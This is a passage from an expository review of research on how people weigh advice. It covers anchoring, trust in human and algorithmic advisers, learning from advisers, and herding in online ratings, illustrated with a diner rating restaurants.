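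Extreme advice had a different effect in an experiment on accuracy with 1,232 people. Some received the highest or lowest estimates from another pool, such as 20 or 60 for a man of 40. People who saw this advice first stayed too close to it and became less accurate. Those who guessed first were less affected, because they could compare the advice with their own guess. Guessing first also gave more accurate answers when the advice was good, because people didn't shift their answers away from it. Both groups did better than people who got no advice.

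A diner who opens a review page sees the advice first. If she would have given 3.0 and the page shows 4.5, she is in the position of the people who heard 60, and the score will probably pull her rating up. If the page shows 3.2, she may move slightly away from it, and the total effect on her rating could be close to zero. An experiment that used only typical scores would then miss an influence that is strong when scores are unusual. But it is uncertain whether diners move away from scores as people did from ages, because enjoyment, unlike age, has no true value.

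### Advice that nobody expected

In most experiments, judges know that they will receive advice and can then revise their first estimate. They might therefore make a rough guess and give it up easily. Outside the laboratory, a friend may volunteer a rating of a restaurant long after the diner has made up her mind. If expecting advice makes people more receptive to it, the usual experiments understate egocentric discounting.

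Five preregistered experiments, three of them with people recruited through the University of Tübingen, tested this idea. In the first, 200 people estimated the carbon footprints of 16 products. Half knew from the start that they would see another person's estimates and could then revise their own. The rest learned this only after finishing all 16. The two groups gave the advice almost the same weight. A gap of about 7 percentage points appeared among people who had not answered a questionnaire about their feelings, when the advice was moderately far from their own estimate. But a second experiment, with 292 people and only advice at that distance, found no such gap.

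In the next two experiments, the chance of getting advice varied between questions, and people were told before each question whether it was 80 or 20 per cent. The 119 people who estimated carbon footprints gave unexpected advice about 4.6 percentage points less weight than expected advice. Among 297 people who estimated how many objects were in a photograph, the difference was 2.3 points. In the last and largest experiment, 1,111 people were told their chance, again 80 or 20 per cent, only once before a whole block of questions, and the difference disappeared.

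Unexpected advice therefore makes judges slightly less receptive in some conditions but not in others, and none of the experiments found a clear effect on accuracy. People who didn't expect advice also didn't expect a chance to revise, so the experiments can't separate the two effects. But a difference of 2 to 5 points is small compared with the shortfall of 20 or 30 points that egocentric discounting usually involves, so the standard findings don't depend much on whether judges expect advice.

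### When the judge anchors the adviser

An adviser may also see a number before judging, if the person asking for advice mentions one. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, studied how often this happens and why. The question "How long do you think this project will take?" leaves the adviser free to form an opinion, but adding "Do you think eight weeks is enough?" supplies an anchor.

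People seeking advice on a quantity included an anchor of this kind between 20 and 50 per cent of the time. The Program on Negotiation's *Seeking Advice from Others* mentions Reddit posts about personal finance. In one, a person who wanted to know how large a down payment to make on a car asked whether $4,000 was enough. Larrick (2026), in the abstract of a later talk, *Including anchors when seeking advice*, puts the figure at about a third.

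Reif and colleagues ran five preregistered studies with 6,981 participants to find out why people include an anchor when they ask for advice, and what effects this has. People who wanted to look capable and hard-working were more likely to include one, while people who wanted to avoid influencing the adviser were less likely to. Advisers did think better of people who included a number. But the advice they gave was less accurate, especially when the anchor was extreme, and people gained less from combining that advice with their own estimate.

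They gained less because the combination counts the seeker's own error twice. Suppose the seeker and the adviser make independent errors, each with a variance of 1. If the seeker asks an open question and averages the two estimates, the error variance falls to 0.5. Now suppose the seeker mentions his estimate and the adviser moves a share v of the way towards it. The adviser's answer then contains v times the seeker's error, and the average of the two estimates has:

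variance of final error = (1 + v²) ÷ 2

If the adviser moves 30 per cent of the way towards the seeker's estimate, the variance of their average is 0.545 instead of 0.5, a small loss. Averaging loses all its benefit only if the adviser repeats the seeker's estimate (v = 1).

People often ask for advice because the adviser knows more, and the loss is larger in that case. If the adviser's typical error is half the seeker's, her error variance is 0.25 when his is 1. If he asks without giving his own number and then averages the two estimates, the variance of the result is 0.31. If he gives his number first and she moves 30 per cent of the way towards it, averaging gives 0.45. Her own knowledge then has a weight of 35 per cent in the final answer, when the most accurate weighting would give it 80.

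The formula also leaves out the risk that the seeker becomes overconfident, since an adviser who has moved towards his number will seem to agree with him. Hütter and Ache describe how people use advice close to their own estimate mainly to become more confident, and *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (Soll, Palley and Rader, 2022) examines how advice can make overconfidence worse. A diner who asks her friend "About a 3, wouldn't you say?" and hears "Maybe 3.5" may conclude that two people independently found the place mediocre.

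People who think harder about a decision before asking for advice are more likely to anchor their adviser, because their own conclusion is on their minds and they put it in the question. *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) found this in two further preregistered studies with 2,109 people.

### What judges learn from past advice

The weight of advice measures how far a judge moves toward the advice on one question. Advice may also change how the judge answers the next question. A student who estimates 2,000 km from London to Rome and is then told 1,400 may suspect that he overestimates distances in general, and guess lower for Paris to Madrid before getting any advice on that distance.

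Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, looked for this carry-over in three experiments. In the first, 189 students estimated flight distances between European capitals. Each student estimated 10 distances without advice, then 20 more with the same adviser throughout, a different adviser each time, or no adviser. Everyone gave a first and a final estimate for every distance.

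In the later phase, the first estimates of students without advice missed the true distance by 70 per cent on average. Students with one adviser missed by 49 per cent and those with changing advisers by 46 per cent, although they had not yet seen any advice about that distance. After they saw it, their errors fell by only about 5 more percentage points. The final estimates of advised students were 28 points more accurate than those of unadvised students, and about 83 per cent of that advantage was already present in their first estimates.

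Students who had been least accurate in the practice phase improved most. Chance would produce some of that pattern, since a very bad run of guesses tends to be followed by a better one. But the unadvised students would then have improved equally by chance, and they did not improve.

The second experiment varied the quality of the advice. In it, 132 students estimated the weights of objects in the room, such as a hammer and an umbrella, without touching them. The adviser had ranked best, middle or worst among 61 people who had done the task before, and students knew which. The table gives the average error of students' first estimates, as a percentage of the true weight.

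| Adviser | Adviser's average error | Error of students' first estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 61 | 33 | 84 |
| Middle of 61 | 150 | 120 |
| None | no adviser | 199 |
| Worst of 61 | 523 | 235 |

Good and middling advice both helped. Students who received the worst adviser's advice did somewhat worse than students without advice, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only about 33 students in each group and errors that varied widely, the experiment could easily have missed moderate harm.

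A third experiment, with 160 students, used flight distances again and compared the best adviser with the worst. Only half the students knew which one they had. First estimates improved for 84 per cent of students with the good adviser and 55 per cent of those with the bad one. Knowing the adviser's rank made no significant difference to how much students learned. The average error of students with the bad adviser rose slightly, but not significantly.

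Schultze and colleagues think judges adopt part of the adviser's calibration, meaning the general level of the adviser's estimates. In their view, judges notice that their own estimates are usually above or below the adviser's and shift all their later guesses towards that level. Judges seem to do this only if the advice looks believable, whereas plain anchoring should have pulled students' later guesses towards the worst adviser's numbers as well.

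The weight of advice therefore did not capture most of the influence of good advice in these experiments, because the formula starts from a first estimate that earlier advice had already changed. Star ratings may work similarly. A diner has no true rating to learn, but after a few meals with a friend who gives 4 stars to any decent dinner, she may start to use 4 that way herself. She would then give higher ratings even when her friend isn't there and she can't see anyone else's score.

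### When recommended options seem more rewarding

Advice can also have a lasting effect by changing how people experience the results of following it. Biele, Rieskamp and others have studied this in experiments where participants choose repeatedly among several options with uncertain payoffs and learn from the results which are worth picking. Some participants receive one recommendation before they start.

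In two experiments reported in *Computational models for the combination of advice and individual learning* (2009), participants received either good or bad advice and kept to it, so good advice improved their results. Mathematical models that combined advice with individual learning fitted the sequence of choices better than a model of individual learning alone.

Biele, Rieskamp and colleagues (2011), in *The Neural Basis of Following Advice*, concluded that the best explanation was an "outcome bonus". People evaluate a result more positively if it came from the option that the adviser recommended. The idea builds on a standard learning rule, which O'Reilly and den Ouden (2015), in *Models of Learning*, describe under the name of the Rescorla-Wagner model. Each option has a value, which is the reward the person expects from it, and the value changes whenever the result differs from the expectation:

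new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

The learning rate is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much a single result counts. In a simplified form of the outcome-bonus model, the recommended option gets an addition:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + bonus − old value)

Suppose a friend recommends a lunch place to a diner who expects any new place to be worth 3.0 stars. Her learning rate is 0.2, and the recommendation adds a bonus of 1 to how good each meal there feels. Her first lunch is worth 3.0, so without the recommendation the value she gives the place would stay at 3.0. With the bonus, the lunch feels like 4.0, and the value rises to 3.0 + 0.2 × (4.0 − 3.0), or 3.2. The second lunch is also worth 3.0, and the value rises to 3.2 + 0.2 × (4.0 − 3.2), or 3.36. The third is poor, worth only 2.5, but it feels like 3.5, so the value still rises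 slightly, to 3.39.

A recommendation might instead just raise her expectations at the start. The table compares the two ideas, with the head start set at 1 star to match the bonus.

| Lunch | Enjoyment | Value with no advice | Value with a head start | Value with an outcome bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | – | 3.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| After the first | 3.0 | 3.00 | 3.80 | 3.20 |
| After the second | 3.0 | 3.00 | 3.64 | 3.36 |
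| After the third | 2.5 | 2.90 | 3.41 | 3.39 |
| After many more, averaging 3.0 | 3.0 | about 3.0 | about 3.0 | about 4.0 |

After three lunches the two ideas give nearly the same value, but later they differ. Each lunch removes a fifth of what is left of the head start, so experience eventually cancels it. The bonus is added at every lunch, so the value settles at the true average plus the bonus. The diner will therefore go on preferring the recommended place, worth 3.0, even if the place next door is really worth 3.5. With a bonus of only 0.4, her value for the recommended place would settle at 3.4, and she would eventually switch if she sometimes tried the other place.

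In simulations by Biele and colleagues, learners with the outcome bonus earned more across many environments than those who learned from advice in other ways, even though the bonus looks like a bias. Well-meant advice is usually good, and the bonus keeps a learner from abandoning a good option after a couple of unlucky early tries. It does the most damage when the adviser is wrong and the difference between the options is smaller than the bonus.

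Brain scans partly supported the model. The septal area and the left caudate, two regions that respond to rewards, showed a stronger reward signal when people had followed the advice than when they had not. Even losses produced a positive response if people had followed the advice. However, participants chose when to follow it, so the two kinds of trial may have differed in other ways, such as how confident people felt.

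The adviser in this research recommended an option without giving a number, so the lasting effect isn't anchoring in the sense of a judgement moving towards a figure. It could still affect ratings. If a person really does enjoy a restaurant more because she followed a friend's recommendation, she will honestly give it more stars, perhaps long after she has forgotten what her friend said. Asking her to ignore her friend's rating of 4.5 would then not remove the effect.

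### Estimating first and asking openly

Rader and colleagues' results favour making an estimate before looking at advice, while Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's seem to favour having no prior opinion. The number of advisers probably explains much of the difference. Larrick notes that the largest gain in accuracy comes from going from one judgement to two. With a single adviser, the judge's own estimate is half of the evidence, and it loses its independence if she sees the advice first. With five or six advisers, her estimate adds little, and the main danger is that she will overrate it.

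Writing down an estimate first is useful in both situations, as long as the judge does not treat it as the answer. With one comparable adviser, she can take the midpoint of their two estimates. With several, she can average all the estimates, including her own. In the calorie experiments, that average was more accurate than the judges in either group. A fixed rule also avoids egocentric discounting, because the judge doesn't have to decide how far to move.

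She also has to keep her estimate to herself until the adviser has answered. People who worry that this will make them seem unprepared can say that they have worked out a figure but would like to hear the adviser's first. Reif and colleagues tested this approach, as Roberto (2025) describes in *How to Ask for Advice (and Why Many Ask Incorrectly)*. In their experiment, it made about as good an impression as stating the figure, and it left the adviser free to disagree.

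A diner rating a restaurant would note her own star rating before discussing the meal with her friend, and then ask, "How many stars would you give it?" A public average is harder to avoid. Unless the site hides it until she has entered her rating, she has to decide on one before she opens the page.

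## How trust in the adviser changes the pull

Suppose a diner hears someone give a new restaurant 4.5 stars. Her own rating will probably move further towards 4.5 if it comes from a friend who has recommended ten good restaurants than if it comes from a stranger at the next table. She may do this on purpose, because her friend's opinion is better evidence. But 4.5 may also be a stronger anchor when it comes from someone she trusts, whether or not she means to use it. The weight of advice doesn't separate these two influences.

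### Good advisers and bad ones

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 results from 129 groups, 17,296 people in all. On average, people moved 39 per cent of the way towards the advice. They moved 32 per cent of the way when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, such as "a novice", 37 per cent when it was neutral, such as "another participant", and 48 per cent when it suggested good advice. Advice counted as good if it came from an expert or was the average of many earlier participants' estimates, which resembles a public score.

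By the formula for two opinions, 32 per cent is the right weight for an adviser whose typical error is about 1.5 times the judge's own. The 37 per cent would suit an adviser whose errors are 1.3 times as large, and the 48 per cent would suit one almost as accurate as the judge. On average, then, people treated supposed novices as only moderately worse than themselves and supposed experts as no better.

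The difference between the weights people gave to advice from poor and neutral advisers is uncertain. It was only just significant in the main statistical model, and Bailey and colleagues treat the two weights as equal in their discussion. They also found signs that journals had published too many studies with high weights. Correcting for this lowered the weights to 29 per cent for poor advisers, 36 for neutral and 41 for good, which narrowed the gap between poor and good advisers from 16 points to 12.

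The kind of question also mattered, but only when the adviser was described neutrally. People then moved 55 per cent of the way towards the advice on subjective or uncertain questions and 35 per cent on questions with a definite answer. Ratings of services count as subjective, so a diner might give a stranger's star rating more weight than studies of flight distances imply. However, the subjective category also includes share-price forecasts, which turn out right or wrong. Bailey and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people took less advice on matters of personal taste than on a difficult factual question.

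In 111 of the 129 groups, people dealt with their adviser only through a computer. Most of this research therefore measures trust in an adviser known only by description, and a diner's trust in an old friend may have a larger effect.

### Titles and track records

A diner can trust a restaurant critic because of the critic's job, or because the critic's last five recommendations were good. In *Evaluating expert advice in forecasting*, Önkal, Gönül and colleagues (2017) call the first basis for trust presumed credibility and the second experienced credibility. They compared the two in four experiments on share prices.

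In the first study, 107 business students in Turkey looked at price charts of real companies with the names removed. Before the main task, two groups saw an adviser's forecasts for 12 shares beside the actual prices. The forecasts missed by an average of 3 per cent for one group and 15 per cent for the other. A control group saw the charts and outcomes without forecasts. All the students then forecast 12 new prices, received identical advice and could revise their forecasts. They gave the advice a weight of 0.42 if they had seen the accurate record, and 0.18 if they had seen the inaccurate record or none.

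These differences disappeared when the researchers used absolute values in the formula, so that a step away from the advice counted as a step towards it. The weights became 0.44, 0.42 and 0.39. Students who had seen poor forecasts, or none, evidently moved away from the advice quite often.

The second experiment tested titles alone. The software told some of the 93 students that the advice came from a well-known financial analyst and others that it came from a taxi driver. The students found the taxi driver realistic because taxi drivers in Turkey often discuss the economy with passengers. They gave the same forecasts a weight of 0.47 when labelled as the analyst's, 0.24 when labelled as the taxi driver's and 0.40 without a label, so the analyst's title added little. Önkal and colleagues suggest that people presume advice is sound until they have a reason to doubt it.

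They conclude that a good record raises the weight of advice, while a title matters mainly when it is unimpressive. But that conclusion depends on the control groups, which gave very different weights, 0.18 and 0.40, to unlabelled advice from an adviser with no record. The control group in the first experiment had already studied 12 charts with their outcomes, which may have made those students more confident in their own forecasts.

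The last two experiments combined an adviser's title with a track record. One involved 65 students, and the other 82 professionals who regularly gave or received financial advice. The table shows the weight people gave the advice, leaving out cases where they moved away from it or past it.

| Title | Record | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Accurate | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Analyst | Inaccurate | 0.15 | 0.36 |
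| Taxi driver | Accurate | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Taxi driver | Inaccurate | 0.16 | 0.25 |

A good record raised the weight students gave the advice by 0.23 on average, while the analyst's title raised it by 0.07, which was not statistically significant. Among the professionals, the record raised it by 0.09 and the title by 0.11, and both effects were significant. Önkal and colleagues infer that students ignore a title once they have a record, while professionals use both.

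The evidence for the first half of that claim is weak. The title had a similar effect on both samples, and with only 15 to 18 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 0.07. The samples differed more clearly in their response to the record, which influenced the professionals much less. Perhaps they were more willing to attribute 12 good or bad forecasts to luck. The table leaves out the 28 per cent of the professionals' responses that fell outside the normal range, which may also matter.

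### Winning and losing a reputation

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that judges form an opinion of an adviser quickly and then revise it unevenly. They called this opinion the adviser's reputation, but it is a form of personal trust because each judge bases it on their own experience. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, report that participants in that study answered general-knowledge questions with either a good or a poor adviser. Nobody told them which they had, so they could judge the adviser only from the correct answers they saw as they went along. They gave the poor adviser a weight of 0.26 and the good one 0.52.

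Later in the research, the accurate and inaccurate advisers both became average in accuracy. People who had started with an accurate adviser reduced the weight they gave the advice by more than people who had started with an inaccurate adviser increased it. Yaniv and Kleinberger concluded that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports a similar pattern with a computer as the adviser. Its 89 participants judged what share of a patch of coloured dots was orange or blue. They received a recommendation on most trials, revised their answer and then saw the true share. The recommendations were always within 1.5 percentage points of the truth at first, could be up to 10 points off for the next 20 trials, and then were accurate again. The table includes the approximate weight that would have minimised error,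 assuming that people's own errors followed a bell curve and were unrelated to the computer's.

| Phase | Average error of own first answer | Average error of recommendation | Best weight | Actual weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.06 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Inaccurate | 2.91 | 5.00 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Accurate again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

People gave the inaccurate adviser about the right weight and the accurate one far too little. Their trust also did not fully recover after the bad spell, which made their revised answers less accurate. Those answers missed by 1.58 points in the first phase and 1.79 in the last, although their unaided answers had improved by then.

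People lost trust mostly because they saw the errors. On the first inaccurate trial, they did not yet know that anything had changed, and the recommendation was often surprisingly far from their own answer. They still gave it a weight of 0.50, compared with 0.59 on the trial before.

*In human–machine trust* suggests why trust might be easier to lose than to gain. Someone who believes an adviser is always close to the truth has to abandon that belief after one large miss, but one good answer is only weak evidence against the belief that an adviser is erratic, since erratic advisers are sometimes right.

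A diner who stops trusting a new acquaintance's restaurant ratings after one terrible meal may be reasoning well, even if the acquaintance has been right several times. Suppose his ratings follow a bell curve around the diner's own later verdict, with a standard deviation of half a star if he is a good adviser and one star if he is a poor one. A rating that turns out exactly right is twice as likely from a good adviser as from a poor one, but a rating that misses by two stars is about 200 times as likely from a poor adviser as from a good one. He would need eight exactly right ratings to make up for that one miss.

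### Confidence in oneself

A judge weighs her trust in the adviser against her view of her own ability. Wang and Du (2018) measured both in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* In their first study, 50 people looked at six photographs of a glass of coins and estimated the number of coins in each. They then saw an unnamed adviser's estimates and could revise their own. On average, they moved 24 per cent of the way towards the advice. They also rated their confidence in their own estimates and their trust in the advice on scales from 0 to 6.

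Each extra point of trust was associated with 0.08 more weight on the advice, and each extra point of confidence with 0.07 less. Together, the two ratings accounted for 51 per cent of the differences between people. By these figures, a person who scored 5 for trust and 2 for confidence would give advice 0.45 more weight than a person with those scores reversed.

The other two studies changed confidence and trust separately. In one, 94 people saw either clear or blurred photographs. Blurring the photographs lowered confidence from 3.52 to 3.01, left trust the same, and raised the weight of advice from 0.36 to 0.45. In the third study, 104 people learned that their adviser either had training in the task or had none. Trust was 3.88 for the trained adviser and 1.75 for the untrained one, with little difference in confidence. The weight of advice was 0.51 for the trained adviser and 0.20 for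 the untrained one.

That last difference is larger than the one in the meta-analysis, partly because the trained adviser's estimates were better. Wang and Du took them from people who had practised, and they acknowledge that the quality of the estimates may explain the effect. Participants had also practised twice with feedback, so they may have recognised sensible estimates. In Wang and Du's analysis, trust accounted for about 0.14 of the difference between advisers, and about 0.15 remained after adjusting for trust and confidence.

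People rated their trust after revising their estimates. Someone who had just moved a long way towards the advice may have called it trustworthy for that reason, so the link between trust and the weight people gave the advice probably looks stronger than it is. The study with blurred photographs gives better evidence, because the researchers changed people's confidence directly and measured it before anyone saw the advice.

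### Knowing that an adviser is good and acting on it

People might underuse good advisers because they fail to notice how good they are. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues tested this with 89 people in two experiments (*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, 2026). Participants watched a cloud of dots for half a second, judged which way it was moving and said how sure they were. An artificial adviser then gave its judgement and confidence, and participants made a final decision. They saw the true direction after every trial, and an answer within 10 degrees of it counted as accurate.

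Each participant worked with seven advisers, for 54 trials with each. The researchers built the advisers from the participant's own results. One copied the participant's accuracy and confidence, one was 20 percentage points more accurate, and one was 20 points less accurate. Two others were as accurate as the participant but more or less confident. For the last two, the researchers changed how well the adviser's confidence on each trial predicted whether the answer was right.

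A statistical model supplied the benchmark. For each trial, it calculated the best final answer from what the participant could have known by then, including both judgements, both confidence levels and everything earlier trials had shown about the adviser.

In the first experiment, advice raised accuracy from 42 to 51 per cent, and no adviser made people less accurate on average. But participants gave the advice a mean weight of 0.36, although the advisers were about as accurate as the participants and deserved a weight of about 0.5. Overall, Zonca and colleagues estimate that people missed accuracy gains of 13 per cent on average, with a range of 2 to 28 per cent.

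People fell furthest short of the benchmark when they worked with the more accurate adviser. They improved by 16 points but finished 12 points below the benchmark and 6 points below the adviser, so they would have done better to copy its answers.

People responded to adviser quality, but too weakly. When an adviser's accuracy was 20 points higher than the participant's, the adviser's weight rose by about 0.06, compared with about 0.17 under the benchmark. A 20-point advantage in confidence raised an adviser's weight almost as much as the same advantage in accuracy, and about twice as much as the confidence justified. A self-assured friend may therefore influence the diner as much as a friend who is usually right.

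Not knowing how good each adviser was explains little of this. When asked, participants correctly identified which adviser was better than they were and which was worse. In the second experiment, Zonca and colleagues showed participants their own accuracy and confidence and the adviser's before each adviser appeared. The mean weight was 0.35, practically unchanged, and people came no closer to the benchmark overall.

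According to Zonca and colleagues, people start by giving advice too little weight, which is egocentric discounting, and then adjust that weight too little for what they know about the adviser. This under-adjustment explains why people lose most with good advisers. It also fits the coloured-dot experiment, where the weight moved only between 0.32 and 0.57 while the best weight ranged from 0.29 to 0.95.

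People varied widely around the averages. The third of participants who came closest to the benchmark gained 13 points of accuracy from advice, while the third furthest from it gained 0 to 2 points with most advisers. Overconfident people gave advice less weight, even though they tended to be less accurate on their own and so needed it more.

### Advice far from one's own view

Trust may also depend on the advice itself. If the diner would have given 4.0 stars, a friend's 4.5 sounds reasonable, but a 1.0 may make her doubt the friend's rating. Some early studies found that people give advice less weight the further it is from their own estimate, which researchers took as a sign of egocentric discounting.

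A judge who is unsure about an adviser has a good reason to behave this way. Suppose a student estimates the length of a long flight, with a typical error of 100 km. He doesn't know whether his adviser is careful, with the same typical error, or guessing, with a typical error of 1,000 km. Careful advice deserves half the weight, and a guess deserves about 1 per cent. The further her estimate is from his, the more likely she was guessing. The table shows how far he should move towards her estimate, assuming errors follow a bell curve.

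| Distance from his estimate to the advice | If he is certain she is careful | If he is 99 per cent sure | If he is 80 per cent sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 50 km | 50 km | 48 km |
| 400 km | 200 km | 187 km | 75 km |
| 1,000 km | 500 km | 10 km | 10 km |

A student who is 80 per cent sure that an adviser is careful should change their estimate more when the advice differs from it by 400 km than when it differs by 100 km, but should hardly change it when the gap is 1,000 km. Trust makes the most difference at the middle distance. When the two estimates are close, even a doubtful adviser is probably careful, and when they are very far apart, even a good record does not make the advice credible. Only a student who is certain that the adviser is careful should give the advice half the weight at every distance.

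Social judgement theory, an older account of persuasion, predicts the same rise and fall, because it holds that people reject opinions too far from their own. Pálfi and colleagues tested that prediction against a simpler one, that people always move further for more distant advice, with each extra step of distance adding less movement.

In one study, 157 general practitioners (GPs) in the UK estimated the risk of bowel cancer for 20 invented patients. The GPs then saw the estimate from QCancer, a risk calculator based on the records of 2.5 million patients, and could revise their own. Their first estimates differed from the calculator's by 16.5 percentage points on average, and they moved 10.2 points towards it.

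GPs moved more when they started further from the calculator's figure, and this increase slowed only slightly with distance. According to the fitted curve, a GP who started 50 points away moved about 26 points further than one who started 10 points away. If the weight had stayed at its initial value, the difference would have been about 31 points. The curve never turned downwards, so the GPs did not reject the calculator when it contradicted them. They probably had little reason to suspect that it was guessing.

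*In human–machine trust* examined the same question separately for each participant. It notes that three earlier studies had disagreed, finding that people gave distant advice less weight, more weight or the same weight. Pooling everyone's answers may have hidden differences between people. A constant weight best described 36 of the 89 participants in both accurate phases of the experiment, and 77 in at least one. Only 4 people gave distant recommendations extra weight in both phases, and nobody gave them less weight in both.

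Those recommendations were never more than 10 points from the truth, so none was absurd. Advice on general-knowledge questions can be wildly wrong, which may be why people in some earlier studies gave distant advice less weight. Star ratings fall somewhere in between, because the scale stops at 5 but a three-star gap between friends is large enough to make either suspect a mistake.

### Algorithms as advisers

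*In human–machine trust* uses "simple averaging strategy" to mean that people average their own answer with the machine's, giving the machine's a constant weight. That weight depends on how reliable the machine has been and is not necessarily half.

The GPs rarely averaged the two estimates evenly, although their average weight was 0.54. They kept their first estimate in 29 per cent of cases and adopted the calculator's in 27 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the weights fell between 0.4 and 0.6. The task may explain the difference from the coloured-dot experiment, which repeated one kind of judgement about a hundred times and showed the right answer after each, so people could settle into a steady habit. The GPs faced a new problem with each patient and never learned whether the calculator was right.

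Half of the GPs also read how researchers had developed the calculator and learned that it distinguished between patients with and without cancer about 90 per cent of the time. This made no clear difference to how far they moved towards its advice. Zonca and colleagues likewise found that describing artificial advisers in advance did little to change how much weight participants gave them.

Evidence on whether people trust machines less than they trust humans is mixed. Pálfi and colleagues report that lay people gave algorithms' advice a weight of 0.35 to 0.45 in one series of experiments, while national security professionals gave it only 0.15 to 0.30. In *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods*, Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues found that people preferred share-price forecasts attributed to a human expert over identical ones attributed to a statistical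 method. But in Hütter and Fiedler's experiments, it made no difference whether a person or a computer gave the advice.

Mistakes may reduce people's trust in a machine more than their trust in a person. *In human–machine trust* cites an experiment by Dietvorst and others in which people lost more trust in an algorithm than in a human after seeing the same error. A diner may stop using a restaurant app after one absurd suggestion, yet forgive a friend for an equally bad tip.

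In two recent studies of AI advice, *Stuck on Suggestions* and *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, people gave the advice more weight than the 39 per cent average in the meta-analysis. But the studies used different tasks, and the advice may have been better.

### Does trust strengthen the anchor?

Trust could lead people to deliberately give an adviser's number more weight, while the unintended pull of the number stays the same for every adviser. Or trust could strengthen the pull itself, making a trusted person's number harder to ignore.

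Trust might only add deliberate weight to advice, or it might strengthen the advice's unintended pull. These possibilities lead to different predictions once a judge learns that the advice is worthless. Suppose a diner would have given a meal 3.0 stars. If a trusted friend says 4.5, she moves halfway, to 3.75. If a stranger says 4.5, she moves a fifth of the way, to 3.3. Now suppose both admit that they made the number up, and she tries to ignore it. If trust only adds deliberate weight, the same unintended pull remains in both cases, perhaps a tenth of the way, and she ends at 3.15 whoever gave the number. If trust strengthens the pull, the friend's made-up number should still move her more than the stranger's.

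The best evidence suggests that trust adds weight to advice on top of its unintended pull. In Schultze and colleagues' experiments on useless advice, that pull did not depend on the quality of the advice.

The studies in this section are consistent with that account but don't prove it. If trust only multiplied the pull, an adviser with no credibility would have no influence. In the meta-analysis, advisers whose descriptions suggested poor advice still moved people 32 per cent of the way towards their advice. But much of that movement probably came from people reasonably guessing that even a "novice" knows something. Only the difference of 12 to 16 percentage points between poor and good advisers can be attributed to their descriptions.

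One result suggests that the source of a number can affect its unintended pull. Meub and Proeger found that useless numbers from other participants had a stronger pull than neutral ones. They attributed this to pressure to conform, which is different from believing that the others are accurate. Friends can also exert this pressure, so a close friendship could strengthen the pull in a way that an expert's title would not.

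## How a displayed average shapes the next person's rating

When a diner enters 3.5 instead of 3.0 because a friend said 4.5, the friend's rating stays at 4.5. On a review site, her 3.5 goes into the average that the next diner sees. If the displayed average pulled her rating up, the new average will be slightly higher than it would otherwise have been, and it will pull the next diner's rating up a little more. Researchers call it herding when people give ratings closer to earlier ratings than they would have without seeing them.

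### A model of the loop

A simple model of this loop gives the displayed average the same weight, a, in every rating:

rating = (1 − a) × own view + a × displayed average

Suppose that each diner's rating gives a weight of 0.3 to the displayed average and 0.7 to their own opinion. Every diner privately thinks a new restaurant deserves 3.5 stars, but the first reviewer is in a good mood and enters 4.5. The second diner sees 4.5 and enters 0.7 × 3.5 + 0.3 × 4.5, or 3.8, so the average becomes 4.15. The third enters about 3.7, and the average falls to 4.0. Without seeing the average, the second and third diners would both have entered 3.5, and the average would be 3.83.

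The same step repeats with each new rating. After n ratings, the average consists of n − 1 old ratings, which carry the old error, and one new rating, which repeats a fraction a of it. Therefore:

error after n ratings = error after n − 1 ratings × (n − 1 + a) ÷ n

The table shows how much of a first rating's one-star error remains in the average.

| Ratings so far | Nobody looks (a = 0) | a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 |
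|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.220 | 0.352 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.044 | 0.113 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.036 |

The weight a = 0.3 is only an illustration, and the true weight will differ between sites and people. With a = 0.3, the average after 100 ratings is still about 0.044 stars too high, compared with 0.010 if nobody looks at the displayed average. The error takes about 840 ratings to fall to 0.010.

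An error of 0.044 stars is too small for a reader to notice. Herding matters more when a restaurant has few reviews or when several early reviewers err in the same direction. If the first five ratings come from the owner's friends and are each one star too high, the average after 100 ratings is 0.05 stars too high when later reviewers don't see the displayed average, and 0.125 stars too high when they do and a = 0.3.

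Herding also makes an average less precise than it appears. If diners' own views vary independently, 100 ratings with a = 0.3 give an average about as precise as 82 independent ratings would. But the ratings vary less than the diners' real opinions, so a reader who judges precision by how well reviewers agree will overestimate how precise the average is.

A score can also affect later ratings by changing who buys. Where tastes differed in the markets Bohren and colleagues studied, the average shifted earnings towards the type of consumer that the early ratings favoured. The model leaves this out because it assumes that the same kinds of people keep rating whatever the score.

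### A random first vote

Comments or restaurants with high early ratings may simply be good, so researchers have to create the early ratings themselves to show herding. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor did this in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), using a news site similar to Reddit, where users vote one another's comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote.

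The next person to see a comment was 32 per cent more likely to vote it up if it had a false up-vote than if it had no vote. This is a relative increase, so if 50 in 1,000 viewers would normally vote a comment up, 66 would do so after a false up-vote. Comments with false up-votes finished with scores 25 per cent higher on average, and MIT News reports that they were 30 per cent more likely to reach a very high score.

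An up-vote could raise later scores without changing anyone's opinion, if it attracted people who vote everything up. Taylor (2013) explains in a blog post, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, how the team separated this effect from changes of opinion. The same users appeared many times in the data and could vote up, vote down or abstain. False votes of either kind led more people to vote, but the team found little evidence that they attracted a particular type of person. Within groups of similar users, however, the share of up-votes changed. Taylor concludes that changes of opinion account for at least part of the herding.

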